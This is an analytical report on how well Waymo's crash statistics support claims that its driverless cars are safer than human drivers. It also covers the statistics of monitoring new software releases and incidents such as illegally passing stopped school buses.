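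Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate, so the researchers would have had to wrongly exclude 139 of the 308 Waymo crashes they judged unreportable. They probably excluded some wrongly, because across all companies, 16% of the crashes they judged unreportable had some police involvement. If the same share of Waymo's 308 belonged in the count, Waymo would have had about 113 reportable crashes, and its rate would still be 44% lower than the human rate. Waymo's rate therefore appears to be lower, but the method can't justify a figure as precise as 68%.

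The study also provides a check on Waymo's benchmarks. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's benchmark injury rates for human drivers are about 1.33 per million miles in Phoenix and 1.69 in Los Angeles. Teoh and colleagues found similar rates of 1.36 and 1.75, even though the two teams used different boundaries and years. In San Francisco, however, Waymo's figure is about 4.56 and theirs is 1.28.

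Geography probably explains most of that gap. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, although Waymo drove mainly in San Francisco during their study. Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the streets its cars use, and dense city streets have more crashes. Waymo's approach seems better suited to the question, but the choice of benchmark greatly affects the result. With the IIHS rate for San Francisco, corrected for under-reporting, the expected total in Waymo's latest figures would fall from 1,024 to about 626. Waymo's 183 crashes would then be 71% fewer than expected instead of 82%.

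### Which crashes disappear

An overall reduction can hide types of crash that have hardly changed. In Waymo's latest data, the biggest improvement is at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes between vehicles, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. It had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93, and 9 with cyclists, compared with 65. Rear-end crashes fell much less, from an expected 169 to 88. They now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

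Most of these crashes seem to involve someone driving into the Waymo. The Waymo was the striking car in only 2 of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes in the IIHS study. Waymos hit the car ahead at a rate 91% lower than human drivers did. They were hit from behind at a 40% lower rate, but with only 13 cases that difference could be chance. The study found no clear improvement in crashes with cyclists. There were only three, and Waymo's estimated rate was slightly above the human rate. The federal order requires reports of very minor contact with cyclists, which may partly explain why this result looks worse than Waymo's injury figures.

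*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares crash types without using mileage, so it can include companies that do not publish theirs. Jang had a language model sort the written crash reports into the categories of a national sample of police-reported crashes, then compared each type's share of automated-vehicle crashes with its share of human crashes. Two differences held however Jang defined a reportable or driverless crash. Under the broader definition of driverless operation, the share of crashes in which a vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. In rear-end crashes above a severity threshold, automated vehicles were the striking vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, whereas the two numbers are equal for human drivers.

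A crash type's share of all crashes does not measure how often it happens. Rear-end crashes rose from 17% of the expected injury crashes to 48% of Waymo's actual ones even though their rate fell by almost half, because the rates of other types fell further. Still, Jang's results agree in direction with Waymo's own rates for intersection and single-vehicle crashes. The single-vehicle finding is firmer because the federal data include a separate field that Jang could use to check the model's sorting, but no such field for turns across a path.

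Jang also found a problem with relying on the descriptions, which the companies write themselves. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party, but the model's classifications, based on the companies' descriptions, matched in only 7. Human readers may be harder to sway, but Teoh and colleagues worked from the same kind of text.

### Empty cars, slow roads and average drivers

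Almost half of the driverless Waymos in the IIHS crash sample, 31 of 64, had nobody inside. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so Waymo would have fewer injury crashes than human drivers even if it drove as they do. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often somebody is hurt in automated and human crashes. This is a serious objection to the injury figures, and Waymo's best reply is the airbag data. Its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% less common than for human drivers.

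Slow roads are harder to rule out as an explanation. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. At least a fifth of the human crashes were on surface roads with limits above 45 mph, where Waymo had no crashes. No published data break down Waymo or human miles by speed limit, so nobody can calculate separate crash rates for fast and slow roads. Waymo's matching by neighbourhood removes part of the problem, but it would not help if Waymo's cars took a quiet street while most people took the busy avenue one block away.

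The comparison also uses the average driver as its standard, although Waymo's own collision avoidance tests use an attentive one. Teoh and colleagues say that having fewer crashes than people does not make a vehicle "safe". Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The average driver is a reasonable standard for estimating the public benefit, but it doesn't show how Waymo compares with an attentive driver. If attentive drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, the benchmark would fall to about 1.9 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 64% lower instead of 82%.

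Insurance data allow a somewhat stricter comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2026) describes a study by Di Lillo and colleagues in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest vehicles. Modern safety equipment therefore explains little of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

### One rate for the whole fleet

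Both Waymo and the IIHS count crashes regardless of who caused them. Teoh and colleagues thought the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes, but they made no such judgement about the human drivers, so the two groups can't be compared on fault. Leaving fault out is sensible in any case, because a car that keeps stopping without good reason may cause rear-end crashes for which the law blames the driver behind.

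The rates also combine every software release since Waymo began driving without a person at the wheel. Waymo does this to have enough crashes for a reliable comparison, and studies of other safety technologies often combine several manufacturers' versions for the same reason. But the combined average is slow to reflect changes between releases. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes after 170 million miles, and the figure was the same at 220 million (Waymo, 2026) and at 271 million.

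That stability could hide a worse release. If Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over the first 220 million, and a new release then raised the rate by half for the next 51 million, the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to about 81%. Waymo keeps earlier versions of its data online, so an outsider can subtract the previous update from the latest one to isolate the most recent quarter. At Waymo's usual rate, a quarter with 51 million miles would include about 34 injury crashes. That is enough to notice a doubling but probably not a 20% rise, and the cars may have run several releases in that time.

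## What past miles say about the next release or city

Waymo's crash record spans many software releases, and whoever approves the next one has to judge how much of that record still applies. Even in the simpler case of a car that never changes and always drives in the same conditions, a clean record proves less than people tend to expect.

### The rule of three

In the fog example, the highest plausible crash rate after n miles without a crash was about 3/n. This assumes that every mile carries the same small chance r of a crash, independent of earlier miles. The chance of no crashes in n miles is then (1 − r)ⁿ, or very nearly e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. Statisticians call this 3/n limit the rule of three. After 10 million miles without a crash, it puts the rate below 0.3 per million miles with 95% confidence, though the true rate could still be 0.29 or zero. The 3 becomes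 4.7 after one crash, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three.

*Driving to Safety*, the 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock that Waymo cited in 2020, applied the rule to deaths on U.S. roads, which stood at 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock found that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. If the fleet were 20% better than human drivers, it would need about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of showing it, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. Statisticians call this chance the power of a test. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" and would also need other methods, such as simulation.

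The table extends their calculation to less severe crashes. All figures assume 95% confidence, and the last two columns also assume 80% power.

| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Crash-free miles to rule out the human rate | Miles to show that a 20% safer fleet beats people | Miles to show that an 80% safer fleet beats people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any police-reported crash, including property damage only | 4.06 | 0.74 million | 30 million | 1.6 million |
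| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.79 million | 33 million | 1.7 million |
| Airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 77 million | 3.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 590 million | 30 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 11 billion | 580 million |

The police-reported crash rate comes from the insurers' institute, and the next three rates come from Waymo's safety page. The death rate comes from Kalra and Paddock, who counted people killed on all U.S. roads in 2013. Waymo's injury rate includes an allowance for unreported crashes and the institute's crash rate does not, which is partly why the top two rows are so close.

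Kalra and Paddock's estimate of billions of miles depends on their assumption that the fleet is only modestly better than human drivers. They calculate that a fleet 5% better would need 215 billion miles. A fleet that is 80% better needs about a twentieth of the distance that one 20% better does. Waymo's fleet is also far larger than the one they assumed. Its total mileage rose by 50.7 million between March and June 2026 (Waymo), and at that pace it covers 14 million miles in less than four weeks.

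Waymo has still driven too few miles to estimate its fatality rate reliably. At the 2013 national rate, its 271.3 million miles would include about three deaths, so a count of one or five would prove very little. The L.A. Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes fatal crashes involving a Waymo in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas, and reports that the Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. Waymo therefore can't use the 275-million-mile figure, which requires a record without deaths.

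Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers is also much easier than measuring how safe it is. Kalra and Paddock's formula requires about 96 crashes to estimate a rate to within 20%. At Waymo's injury rate, that takes about 140 million miles. At its serious-injury rate of three crashes in 271.3 million miles, it would take almost 9 billion.

### Five million miles on a new release

Suppose Waymo introduces a new release. Human drivers have 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, and the fleet has had 0.7. Over 5 million miles, which the whole fleet drives in nine days, human drivers would have 19 injury crashes and the new release should have about 3.5.

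Waymo needs to decide how many injury crashes in a new release should raise an alarm. If the alarm is set at eight or more, a release as safe as earlier ones will trigger it less than 3% of the time.

| True rate of the new release (per million miles) | Expected crashes in 5 million miles | Chance of eight or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (no change) | 3.5 | 3% |
| 1.0 | 5 | 13% |
| 1.4 (twice as bad) | 7 | 40% |
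| 3.8 (as bad as people) | 19 | over 99% |

A release that has lost all of Waymo's advantage would almost certainly set off the alarm, but a rise from 0.7 to 1.0, or 43% more injuries, would usually go unnoticed. Waymo would need nearly 60 million miles on one release to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise with the same kind of test and a 5% false alarm rate. That is more than the fleet drove in the second quarter of 2026.

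Serious injuries are much harder to monitor. A release as bad as human drivers would cause about one serious-injury crash in 5 million miles, and it would have a 35% chance of causing none over that distance. A release with ten times Waymo's current rate would have a 58% chance of causing none. A new release's first weeks on the road therefore provide almost no evidence about its serious-injury risk, and any confidence has to come from testing or from older miles.

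### When older miles still count

Combining data from several releases makes sense if their crash rates are nearly the same. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that a simple safety system, separate from the learned software, could keep the overall rate steady by catching most dangerous errors while the rest of the software changes. But they warn against assuming the rate is constant just because it has looked constant in the past.

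Pooling miles from before and after a software update is easiest to justify when the update is small and the same cars drive the same streets. It is harder to justify after engineers retrain a large part of the driving model, because a change meant to improve merging might also affect how the car yields to cyclists. Zhao and colleagues treat a thoroughly retrained component as a significant change that could alter the failure rate.

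Another way to avoid pooling is to look only at recent miles. Waymo's March and June totals both imply three serious-injury crashes, so the fleet seems to have had none in the 50.7 million miles between them. The rule of three then puts the recent rate below 0.06 per million miles, about 70% under the human rate of 0.21. This result is useful because it doesn't depend on miles driven with 2021 software. However, police reports are most likely to be missing for the newest quarter.

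After some changes, such as the move from surface streets to freeways, little of the earlier data can be pooled with the new. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that a recall filing lists eleven closed-lane incidents on freeways between October 1 and November 9, none of which led to a collision or injury. Incident-free driving on city streets, however extensive, could not have ruled out these incidents.

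Snow and new vehicles raise a similar problem. Waymo designed its new taxi, the Ojai, to handle snowy roads better, but according to the L.A. Times its rollout begins in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix. Those miles will test the vehicle, but not in snow. Even once the cars drive in snow, the fleet's average could hide a problem. If they drove 5% of their miles in snow and crashed five times as often there, the overall injury rate would rise only from 0.7 to 0.84, still far below 3.8.

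A new city is usually a smaller change, because many of its streets resemble those in other cities. But applying the existing crash record to it requires an argument about which differences matter and how certain it is that the rest do not.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian statistics can quantify such an argument. An assessor starts with a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the possible crash rates, and updates it as miles accumulate. Zhao and colleagues point out that few people can justify a complete prior. An engineer might be able to defend the claim "I am 90% sure that we met our goal", but not a probability for every possible rate. When crashes are rare, the probabilities the assessor invents to complete the prior can determine the result.

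Conservative Bayesian inference avoids filling the gaps. It takes only the claims that the assessor can defend, considers every prior that fits them, and reports the lowest confidence that any of those priors would give. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the fatality rate is at or below a goal ε, and wants to show that it is below a looser limit p. The worst prior puts all the remaining doubt just above p, because a clean record would quickly rule out a rate much higher than that. After n miles without a death, the confidence is at least approximately:

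θ / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−(p − ε)n))

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human fatality rate and ε at a hundredth of it. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as people. An assessor who starts out 10% sure needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million lies between the two, but their 95% limits how often a car less safe than people would pass the test, not the probability that this car is less safe.

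The method's assumptions are explicit, but the number of miles it requires depends heavily on the initial confidence. Raising that confidence from 10% to 90% cuts the requirement by more than 400 million miles, and the support for the 90% has to come from outside the driving record. Zhao and colleagues suggest verifying the safety systems and checking how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to be sound. For Waymo, much of this support would have to come from simulations and track tests, which a company that wants to expand has a strong incentive to judge generously.

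The same approach can carry confidence from an old release to a new one, or from one city to another. Suppose the old release has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor has some confidence that the new one is no worse. Zhao and colleagues work out how many more miles the new release must drive to support the same claim.

| Confidence that the new release is no worse | Further miles without a death |
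|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A doubt of 1% requires 19 million miles. In the last row, a new release with a good predecessor needs more miles than the 69 million that the old one needed from scratch. This is because the old release began with 90% confidence that it met a very strict goal, while the new one begins only with the weaker claim that it is probably no worse than the old one. The worst prior assumes that the release fails the limit in the remaining 20% of doubt.

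Past a certain point in this model, extra miles on the old release reduce confidence in the new one. They show that the old release was extremely good, which makes it easier for the new one to be worse. This result comes partly from using the most pessimistic prior, and a less cautious assessor would find it excessive. Still, it is a reasonable warning against treating an excellent record as a guarantee for what comes next.

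*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to a car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. Difficult situations make up 14% of its winter driving and 9% of its summer driving, which supports 90% confidence that summer is no riskier. Even so, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The paper keeps the software the same and leaves updates to future work. Its example also moves from harder conditions to easier ones. A company that takes a record from Phoenix to Denver is moving to harder weather, so it would struggle to defend the claim that the new conditions are no riskier, which the transfer depends on.

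Another approach is to forecast reliability by extrapolating a trend. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted reliability models to 51 months of takeovers by Waymo's test drivers, while Waymo kept updating its software. The 2020 paper says that such forecasts are useful for planning but should not be the direct basis for safety decisions. The reason, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), is that improvement may not be steady, so each version needs some road testing of its own.

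All of these methods also assume that each mile adds new evidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops that assumption and finds that doubt about independence eventually undermines confidence, however long the run without failures. A fleet that repeats the same few routes every day could accumulate a long record while testing very little.

### Weighting the evidence from other cities

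Insurers have a related problem when they have to price a policy in a city where Waymo has barely driven. They use credibility theory, which blends a city's own crash rate with the average for all cities:

estimate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the average rate

The weight Z runs from 0 to 1. It rises with the amount of local driving and with the size of the real differences between cities. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, by Doyeon Jang, applies this weighting to 648 Waymo crashes between June 2025 and April 2026. The rates below are per million miles and include very minor collisions, so they are much higher than Waymo's injury rate.

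| City | Crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Own rate | Weight on own rate | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Even Phoenix, with almost 47 million miles, gets less than half its estimate from its own record. Part of the variation between cities may come from the mileage estimates. Jang divided the total according to each city's share of all Waymo's miles through 2025, which gives too few miles to cities where the service grew late. Austin gets 6.3% of the miles, but it accounted for about 10% of those added in the second quarter of 2026. Assigning it more miles would lower its high crash rate.

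Jang then builds a fuller model for cities with no record. The model assumes that crashes occur at random around an underlying rate, which depends on road and weather conditions, the city, the software version, and how that version performs in that city. It also assumes that similar cities have similar risks. To measure similarity, Jang trains a neural network on road layouts, population, commuting and human crash records from 5,239 small map areas. On a scale where 1 means identical, Boston scores 0.87 with San Francisco, and Denver scores 0.76 with Austin.

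For Denver, the model predicts about 1 crash per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 3.9. For Boston it predicts 1.2 (0.1 to 8.3), and for Miami 0.7 (0.05 to 11.3). The wide intervals are reasonable, because data from four cities provide little information about a fifth. The central predictions are harder to accept, because the lowest rate among the four cities was 2.9 crashes per million miles.

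The published formula for a new city probably leaves out the effect of the software version, which would explain the low predictions. The model's estimated crash rate for the version running in about 99% of the crashes is roughly six times the baseline. Multiplying the three predictions by six gives about 4 to 7 crashes per million miles, close to the rates in the existing cities. Anyone who used the published numbers without this adjustment would think a new city that did as well as Phoenix was doing unexpectedly badly.

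Jang also could not show that the model's measure of similarity between cities improves its predictions. Jang removed each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. Allowing cities to differ gave far better predictions than using one rate for all, but using the learned similarities did no better than ignoring similarity. Jang estimates from simulations that it would take about twelve cities to reliably detect an advantage over a simpler measure, and those simulations assume that the learned similarities are correct. Waymo already operates in more than twelve cities, but its public comparison covers only five.

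The crash reports contain only three software version labels, so an outsider can compare Phoenix with Denver but has little basis for comparing one month's release with the next. Waymo has the mileage and crashes for each release and could run this part of the model properly.

### Limiting harm while the evidence builds

Nobody can know a new release's crash rate in advance, but the mileage caps that Waymo's Safety Board sets can limit how many people are exposed while Waymo finds out. The expected number of extra crashes is the increase in the crash rate multiplied by the miles driven before Waymo reacts. A release with the same injury crash rate as human drivers would cause 3.1 extra injury crashes per million miles, so a cap of half a million miles would limit the expected harm to about 1.6 extra crashes, and a cap of 5 million to about 16.

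A small first stage can still catch a very bad release. In half a million miles, a normal release would have two or more injury crashes about 5% of the time, while a release that crashed as often as human drivers would have two or more 57% of the time. But moderate faults will get through. A release with 1.0 injury crashes per million miles would cause only 1.5 extra injury crashes in 5 million miles, but about 60 extra in a year at the fleet's current pace.

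Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini have given this kind of gradual expansion a mathematical basis, which they call confidence bootstrapping. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how they tie each stage of a deployment to a conservative lower limit on the chance of no failure in a fixed future period. Because the limit covers a fixed period rather than all future driving, a short record can help to establish it. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), they regard some bootstrapping as inevitable, because any claim of safety before deployment has a real chance of being wrong.

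Suppose Waymo is 90% sure that a release has no dangerous new fault, and has no idea how often such a fault would cause harm if there were one. Before any driving, it can be only 90% sure of avoiding that harm over a long distance. After a million miles without trouble, the chance of another 100,000 trouble-free miles is at least 99.6%, however common the fault might be. The chance is at least 97.4% for another million miles and 92.7% for another 10 million. The chance is highest for a short next stage because a common fault would probably have appeared already, and a rare one is unlikely to appear in so few miles. The guarantee weakens when a stage is much longer than all the driving before it, so the fleet should expand in proportion to its experience.

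This confidence carries over to the next release only with a further argument that the update has not added a fault, as in the calculations by Zhao and colleagues. Without one, the mile count restarts at zero. Frequent updates therefore leave a slow rollout little time to accumulate miles. If only a tenth of the fleet runs the new release, 5 million miles take about three months.

A phased rollout offers a comparison that Waymo's public figures lack. While some cars in a city run the new release and others run the old one, both groups drive in the same weather, roadworks and traffic. A difference between the groups is much easier to attribute to the software than a difference between this spring and last.

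### Looking too often

Anyone monitoring a rollout will want to check the results every day, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. A 95% test gives a false alarm 5% of the time if they run it once. If they run it after each of ten equal batches of data and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%, and with twenty batches it rises to about 25%.

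Waymo updates its public figures every quarter, but its 95% intervals come from standard methods that assume the data are analyzed only once. Repeated analysis hardly affects the main result, because no plausible number of analyses would lead a fleet no safer than human drivers to show 183 injury crashes instead of about 1,024. It matters much more for small differences between releases. It also matters if managers can extend a disappointing stage until the numbers improve, since random variation will eventually produce a good week.

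One solution is to decide in advance when to check the data and divide the 5% between the checks. With five planned checks, each could use a 1% threshold. Another is Abraham Wald's sequential test, developed in the 1940s, which allows constant checking. To decide between rates of 0.7 and 1.0 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo would keep a running score, adding 0.36 for each crash and subtracting 0.3 for each million miles. It would raise an alarm if the score reached 2.8 and clear the release if the score fell to −1.6. In the first 5 million miles, it would take about 12 crashes to raise the alarm instead of eight. But Waymo would reach a decision after about 27 to 34 million miles on average, roughly half the distance the fixed test needs.

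Choosing among outcomes has the same effect as looking too often. Waymo reports 11 types of crash in five cities, which makes 55 possible comparisons. Even if its cars were exactly as safe as people, two or three of these would probably look significant by chance. In June 2025, Waymo narrowed its main page to serious injuries, airbag deployments and injuries of any kind, on the grounds that these measure safety most directly. That is a sound reason, and the figures for minor collisions can still be downloaded. But Waymo made the choice after seeing years of results, so the next release would be a cleaner test if the company named the outcome, the mileage and the alarm threshold before the first car ran it.

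## Single incidents that crash rates do not show

A fleet can drive dangerously in some situations and still have very few crashes if nobody happens to be in the way. In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Drivers have to wait for these buses because a child may be about to cross the road. The documented incidents ended without a collision, so they are not counted in crash rates.

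### Passing stopped school buses

A video from Atlanta made the case public. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and away along its other side. Waymo said that the bus was blocking the driveway its car was leaving and that the lights and stop sign were not visible, NewsNation reported in *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. It had only one media report and no crashes, but it thought similar incidents had very likely already happened because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

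School buses in Austin carry cameras that film passing vehicles. Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the school district searched its footage for Waymos after the Atlanta incident, although its bus drivers had not reported any. The district found 19 violations between August 19, the first day of school, and November 14. In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

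Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software update. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking "priority vehicles", including school buses. A release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed a different part of the software, which predicts what other road users intend to do. After that change, the older feature could now cause a car that had stopped for a school bus to treat itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road.

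| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 22, 2025 | Waymo's monitoring picks up the first event it later links to the fault, on the same day as the Atlanta video |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| October 30 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee orders a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| November 5–17 | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| November 20 | Austin's school district demands that Waymo stop driving at school-bus hours |
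| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |
| January 23, 2026 | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opens its own investigation |
| November 6 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix worked |

Waymo finished installing the fix eight weeks after the first event, and its cars would have driven about 16 million miles in that time. That is fairly quick for a fault that had hurt nobody, and it shows that field safety, the process behind the twelfth approval criterion, can lead to a fix without a crash prompting it. Waymo says that its engineers identified the fault in October while analyzing a rise in such events, but it does not say whether they had started before NHTSA contacted the company, so it is unclear whether Waymo found the fault on its own. NHTSA learned of the problem from a video, and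 the school district learned of it from its own cameras.

### After the fix

Waymo told the Austin district on November 5 that it had updated its software. The district then recorded five more violations and concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". This conclusion was premature, because the last of the five was on November 14, when some cars may still have been running the old software. A video from December 1 is stronger evidence for the district's view. In Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving*, the district's police chief says the bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute when the Waymo passed.

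The school district, Austin ISD (2025), demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused. The police chief told WSMV that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment" (*Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025). On November 24, Topka (2025), writing for NHTSA in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during those hours, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall.

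An incident on January 12 had a different cause, a remote worker's mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that correctly stopped for a bus in Austin and asked a remote worker in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop. The software fix could not have prevented the worker's mistake, which falls under the operational layer of Waymo's safety case.

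The violations may also have had other causes. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin had counted 23 violations and Atlanta nine by late January. Atlanta's count starts in May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blames. Waymo's recall report links only 12 citations to the fault, all from September 25 to November 14.

In November 2026, NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. In a new query covering 2,895 vehicles, the agency will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the public version of the filing hides the total.

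Without the total number of incidents and their dates, knowing that most came after the fix reveals little about whether it reduced the problem. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and the period since the fix is much longer. If there were 10 incidents in those two months and 15 in the next eight, most would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen by 62%. NHTSA's statement therefore shows that the violations continued, but not how often. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's statement that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car is unlikely to be cited for passing a bus if the bus has no working camera and no police officer is nearby.

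### Why the crash rate barely notices

When a Waymo illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, its mileage increases but the crash count does not, so the crash rate falls very slightly. The federal crash-reporting order does not require companies to report such incidents. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA therefore asked Waymo for videos of incidents that were "not reportable" and for the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

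The lack of collisions is weak evidence that the behaviour was safe. If none of the 32 violations in Austin and Atlanta led to a collision, that rules out only a collision risk above about 9% per pass. Few parents would accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 at a bus stop, but if that were the true risk, there would still be a 97% chance of no collision in 32 passes.

Waymo nevertheless defended itself with crash statistics when it announced the recall. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, cited "12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians" than human drivers (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). That figure covers all of the fleet's driving, of which encounters with school buses are a tiny part.

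In January, Peña made the more relevant claim that Waymo's performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers". CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes him mentioning the more than 10,000 violations a year that Austin used to record from human drivers. But there are far more human drivers than Waymos. Waymo's 23 violations in Austin in five months would come to about 40 in a full school year, or 0.4% of 10,000. Its cars would have been better than people there only if they made up more than about 0.4% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Peña said that they meet thousands of school buses a week nationwide, but gave no figure for Austin.

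### How other problems came to light

Collisions with fixed objects are easier to detect. In 2024, NHTSA investigated Waymo incidents that included collisions and unexpected driving near traffic-control devices. Waymo had reported the collisions, as the federal order required, and in 2025 it recalled software that could let its cars hit barriers such as gates and chains. But NHTSA relied on public reports for the incidents without a collision, such as cars entering construction zones or driving in opposing lanes near oncoming traffic.

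When a major power failure knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars froze and blocked other vehicles (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). The problem was obvious without a report. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* says that Waymo shut down the service, staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars, and one emergency vehicle was delayed for 40 minutes. These details need confirmation, because the same article misdescribes the January school-bus incident.

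The approval criterion for impeded progress sets target rates for improper stops and strandings. A low average rate is reassuring if cars get stuck one at a time, but a shared cause can stop many of them within minutes, when roadside crews are least able to reach them and emergency vehicles most need clear streets. A prediction based on ordinary days would not account for this risk.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a serious crash in October 2025 caused by a stopped Waymo that was not itself hit. A routing error had sent the car, which was not approved for freeways, onto US 101 just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it in the next two minutes. A fifth, a Honda SUV, hit a pickup truck in the next lane, and the truck broke through a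 railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

Waymo reported one crash to NHTSA in which nothing had hit its car, so its rule for calculating crash rates would exclude the case. In March 2026, another Waymo reached the edge of its permitted area in Miami and stopped diagonally across a freeway on-ramp, where it stayed for 45 minutes until a tow truck arrived. Nobody crashed, and the incident came to light because the passenger described it on Reddit. The fix has to come before the car reaches the ramp, because the driving software had no good place to stop once the car was on the freeway.

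Freeway construction zones are a second case of a problem returning after a remedy. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June, and resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The recall followed several incidents in Arizona and California in which the software had failed to recognize closed ramps and construction zones. In November, three cars drove into another construction zone. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV complained this happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. As with the school buses, the incidents and the recall show that Waymo can recognize a fault, but they don't show that it can tell whether the fault has been fixed.

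### A reading of 78 crashes

Reading individual crash reports can reveal more than counting them. A journalist writing for Understanding AI read Waymo's reports to NHTSA from August 15, 2025 to March 16, 2026, and selected the 78 crashes of driverless cars that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
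| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Somebody crashed into a moving Waymo in another way | 12 |
| Nobody hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Mixed or unclear fault | 4 |

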